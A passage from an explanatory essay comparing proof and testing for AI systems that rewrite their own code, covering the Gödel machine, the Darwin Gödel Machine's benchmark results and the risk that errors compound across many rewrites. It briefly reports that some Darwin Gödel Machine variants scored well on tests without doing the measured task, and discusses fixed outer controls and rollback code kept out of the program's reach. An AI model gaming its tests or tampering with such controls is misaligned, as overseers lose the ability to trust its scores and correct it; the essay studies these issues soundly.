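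The designer still has to trust the proof system to conclude that the successors will take the chocolate. Payor also calls the solution brittle. For example, the program rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof exists, even though anyone who trusts the proof system can see that such a successor is safe.

Demski has lost interest in this approach. In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, he writes that probabilistic results seem strong enough and need less suspicious-looking tricks. Payor suspects that whatever works with probabilities could also work in logic. One of his readers suggested that the program might accept a small risk of failure at each step, as long as the risks shrank fast enough. If the first successor had one chance in 1,000 of failing, and each later one had half the risk of the one before, the chance of any ever failing would be below one in 500. With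 a constant risk of one in 1,000, 1,000 successors would have only about a 37 per cent chance of all succeeding.

Payor replied that the program would need a reason to think its probabilities were sensible on the questions that mattered. The program that is certain about the bridge could calculate that its successors were almost sure to be safe. The best source of well-grounded probabilities Payor knew of was a logical inductor, whose guarantees allow any finite amount of error.

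## Does testing work as a substitute for proof in systems that rewrite their own code?

Programmers usually run a new version of their code to see whether it works better, and rarely prove that it will. A self-modifying agent could do the same, and comparing two designs shows what it would gain and lose.

### A machine that waits for a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave his proof-based machine two parts to start with: a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and may be quite poor, and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms about the hardware, the program's own code, the environment and the utility function. It then repeats this loop:

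1. It generates a candidate rewrite and a proof.
2. It checks whether the proof ends in a "target theorem", which states that making this rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is.
3. If so, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace the searcher too. If not, the search goes on.

If the program leaves its code as it is, it can keep searching for something better. Suppose the delivery program finds code that would earn an extra £100 a day but would delete the searcher to free memory. If it waits ten days, it has an even chance of finding similar code that earns an extra £150 a day, and if it doesn't, it can still install the first. With 100 days left, installing now is worth £10,000, while waiting is worth an average of £125 a day for 90 days, or £11,250, so the program waits. With 40 days left, installing now is worth £4,000 and waiting is worth £3,750,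 so it installs the code now.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows from this comparison. Any rewrite the machine makes is better than waiting for its searcher to find another. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also need to be true, at least about whatever the rewrite affects. Otherwise, the machine could prove that a disastrous rewrite was useful.

The proof must also account for every later rewrite the first one makes possible. Schmidhuber counts this as a strength, since the machine needs no separate proof about how it will change the way it changes itself. But if the new version will also act on proofs, the machine faces the Löbian obstacle.

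### Why useful proofs are hard to find

Some target theorems should be easy to prove. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes a moment to install, the machine can show that it is worthwhile without calculating the exact utility of making the change or of leaving the code alone. But some useful rewrites have no proof in the machine's system, and others have proofs too long for it to find. Schmidhuber wasn't troubled by this, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong, since programmers often improve code without being able to prove that they have.

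The search for a proof can be extremely slow. Schmidhuber's searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰. Even if that program needed only a single step, a computer running a billion steps a second could take about 3,000 years to reach it. The machine may eventually find a faster way to search, but it has to use the old search to prove that the new one is better.

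Often nobody has the axioms a proof would need either. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. Giving the agent a tool for running tests might not help as expected, because the tool could confuse a model that works well with a different tool. A proof would need axioms about how the model responds to each tool. Schmidhuber's machine can reason with probabilities, but its axioms still have to supply them.

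Schmidhuber had used testing in the 1990s in his "success-story algorithm," which let a program change itself and occasionally undid changes that had not been followed by faster gains in reward. He considered the Gödel machine more powerful in theory, partly because testing a lifelong way of behaving would take the whole lifetime. A proof can cover future behavior that no one has tested.

### A machine that tests its rewrites

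The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which has tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent agent, and a separate language model analyzes the parent's failures and proposes an improvement. The parent writes the change into a copy of its own code, and the system tests the new agent on programming tasks.

The system archives every variant that still runs and can edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. When it picks a parent for a new variant, it favours agents with high scores and few working offspring. With the settings that Zhang and colleagues used, it is about ten times as likely to pick an agent that solves half the tasks as one that solves a fifth, if neither has working offspring. Once the better agent has nine and the other still has none, it is about equally likely to pick either. Keeping weaker variants helped,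 because two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

The agents could change their tools, instructions and working methods, but not the language models, the tests, the archive or the rule for picking parents. None of them had to decide whether to trust its successor, because a fixed outer program selected which variants to keep.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved far more tasks than the first one. Each control in this table removes or changes one part of the design. SWE-bench Verified contains real problems from software projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages.

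| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (sample) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always builds on the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, scores rose by 19 points when the starting agent rewrote other agents but stayed the same itself. Letting improved agents do the rewriting added another 11 points. However, the full run cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for either of the first two controls, so some of the difference may come from the extra computing. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7 per cent.

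### How far to believe the scores

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the starting agent scored 14.2 per cent and the best agent 30.7 per cent, an improvement of 16.5 points, compared with 24 points on the sample. Picking the highest scorer tends to exaggerate progress, because it favours lucky agents as well as good ones. If 80 agents each have a 40 per cent chance of solving any given task, and each attempts 60 tasks, the luckiest will typically score about 55 per cent. Zhang and colleagues reduced this effect on SWE-bench Verified by testing the leading agents on 140 further tasks.

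The best agents had mixed results when tested in new conditions. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, against 19.0 per cent for the starting agent. With the same model, the agent developed on Polyglot scored 36.8 per cent on that benchmark, barely above the starting agent's 35.6 per cent. Improvements made on SWE-bench Verified carried over to Polyglot, raising the score there from 14.2 to 28.9 per cent.

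The main benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has since turned out to be faulty. Zhang and colleagues chose it because people had checked that its tasks were solvable. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. OpenAI found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. The research organisation Epoch AI also rates the benchmark as flawed in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Memorised answers alone can't explain the rise from 20 to 50 per cent, because the same frozen model powered both agents. But better tools may have helped the later agent use what the model remembered.

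Zhang and colleagues also found that a variant can score well on a test without doing the task the test was meant to measure. A test is an independent check only if the agent can't pass it that way. If it can, a high score is little better as evidence than Roxanne's ten successes with her fuel gauge.

Later systems have changed what gets tested and what stays fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants does. This is closer to Schmidhuber's idea that a rewrite should be judged by the later rewrites it leads to. Live-SWE-Agent alters its own tools while working on a problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and has improved in several fields. But a system that can edit more of itself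 has fewer fixed parts left to catch its mistakes.

### A thousand rewrites in a row

Only 51.3 per cent of the Darwin Gödel Machine's variants on SWE-bench Verified could still edit code. If the system had accepted every rewrite without checking it, and each rewrite had the same chance of breaking this ability, the ability would have survived ten rewrites in a row only about once in 800 attempts. The failures did little harm because the system could detect them and return to an earlier agent. It would be much harder to detect a fault that appears only in unusual conditions, such as when two bridges close at once.

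If the delivery program's rewrites each carry an independent risk of one in 1,000 of a serious fault, the chance that 1,000 of them are all sound is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, the same as for a chain of 1,000 successors. To raise this to 99 per cent, the program would have to reduce the risk per rewrite to about one in 100,000. Testing could hardly confirm such a low risk, since even 300,000 sound rewrites in a row would give only about 95 per cent confidence that the risk was that small.

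Checks can improve the figure a great deal if the program can undo the faulty rewrites they find.

| Assumption | Chance that no fault remains after 1,000 rewrites |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, no checks | 37% |
| A test catches 90% of faults, and the program undoes them | 90% |
| A second test independently catches 90% of the faults that the first misses | 99% |
| A second test misses the same faults as the first | 90% |

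Retesting therefore helps only if the new test can find faults that the old one missed. Running the same orders through the program again would catch an occasional glitch, but not a mistake about a bridge that none of those orders crosses. Reversal also has to come in time, because restoring last week's code won't bring back a collapsed bridge. And a rewrite might damage the code that does the restoring, which is a good reason to keep that code out of the program's reach.

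Errors may not be independent either. In the extreme case, all the rewrites share one possible flaw, which has a probability of 0.1 per cent. The chance that all 1,000 are sound is then 99.9 per cent, but if one is faulty, they all are. The reliability of the program's method might also be uncertain. If the risk per rewrite is equally likely to be 0.01 per cent or 0.19 per cent, the average is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance that all 1,000 are sound is about 53 per cent. In both cases the expected number of faulty rewrites is still one.

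One fault can also lead to others, since each version writes the next. This seems to have happened in the control that always built on the latest working version, where a poor rewrite made later improvements harder. Such a chain doesn't change the 37 per cent figure, which covers only the cases without a fault, but it makes the remaining 63 per cent worse.

Proved rewrites share a source of error because they all depend on the same axioms, but this risk doesn't grow with each rewrite. If the program is 99 per cent sure that its axioms are true, and can rely on its hardware and proof checker, then 1,000 proved rewrites are together at least 99 per cent likely to be sound. This is an advantage of proof over testing, though it applies only to what the program has proved.

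### Does the logical obstacle matter in practice?

Sceptics about the Löbian obstacle point out that people make reasonable predictions about their own behaviour without first proving their reasoning sound. Engineers also prove useful facts about programs, even though no method can settle every question about every program. Their tools may return "yes", "no" or "unsure". A self-modifying agent could use such a tool and try a different rewrite whenever the result was "unsure". For example, the delivery program might accept new code only if the tool showed that the code never alters the file of bridge limits.

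Defenders of the research reply that these tools work because someone has already chosen a suitable property and a way to prove it. The tools also need existing code to examine. The first version of a program can't examine the code of its millionth successor, which hasn't been written yet, so it needs the kind of general argument that runs into the obstacle.

The defenders also doubt that ordinary judgement is reliable enough. They imagine a person who can edit her own mind and makes billions of small changes, carefully but fallibly. They expect she would either end up with very different values or stop because she wasn't confident enough to continue. The arithmetic partly supports them, since for a billion independent changes to have a 99 per cent chance of all being sound, the risk per change would have to be about one in 100 billion. But this doesn't show that she needs proofs, because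 she could make fewer changes, or have someone else check them and keep a way to undo them.

Reviewers discussed the same issue when Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, was considering funding MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) include three reviews of a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. Fallenstein and Kumar had built a version of the ladder of theories in HOL, a logic that computers can use to check proofs.

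The external reviewer called this "an important milestone", but noted that nobody had yet tried it on a program that updates itself. The doubts about practical relevance came from two of Open Philanthropy's own advisers. One thought the obstacle was probably no problem for probabilistic reasoners that judge their reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. This adviser also thought people would probably have to learn from experience how reliable AI systems are, but cautioned that the case was not conclusive. The other expected AI systems to use logic only where it helped, and thought that if the obstacle did arise, designers could simply allow for a large finite number of successors.

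Soares (2016), replying for MIRI in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, conceded that advanced AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic and that sound probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the problem. He studied the problem in logic because logic offered the best available tools for describing how a reasoner with limited time thinks about programs, including itself. He argued that a rule of thumb probably won't work very well if it approximates a method that doesn't work, and that settling for a large finite number of successors would avoid the problem without explaining it. He thought the remaining disagreement was largely about how hard it would be to make smarter-than-human AI systems serve human interests without a principled understanding of how they reason.

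The Darwin Gödel Machine fits the first adviser's expectation, since its designers measured its reliability but proved nothing about it. It improved without any solution to the Löbian obstacle. But it made only 80 rewrites per run, in an isolated environment where failures did little harm, and a fixed program controlled the archive throughout. The defenders worried about much longer series of rewrites, in which a single undetected mistake might be permanent.
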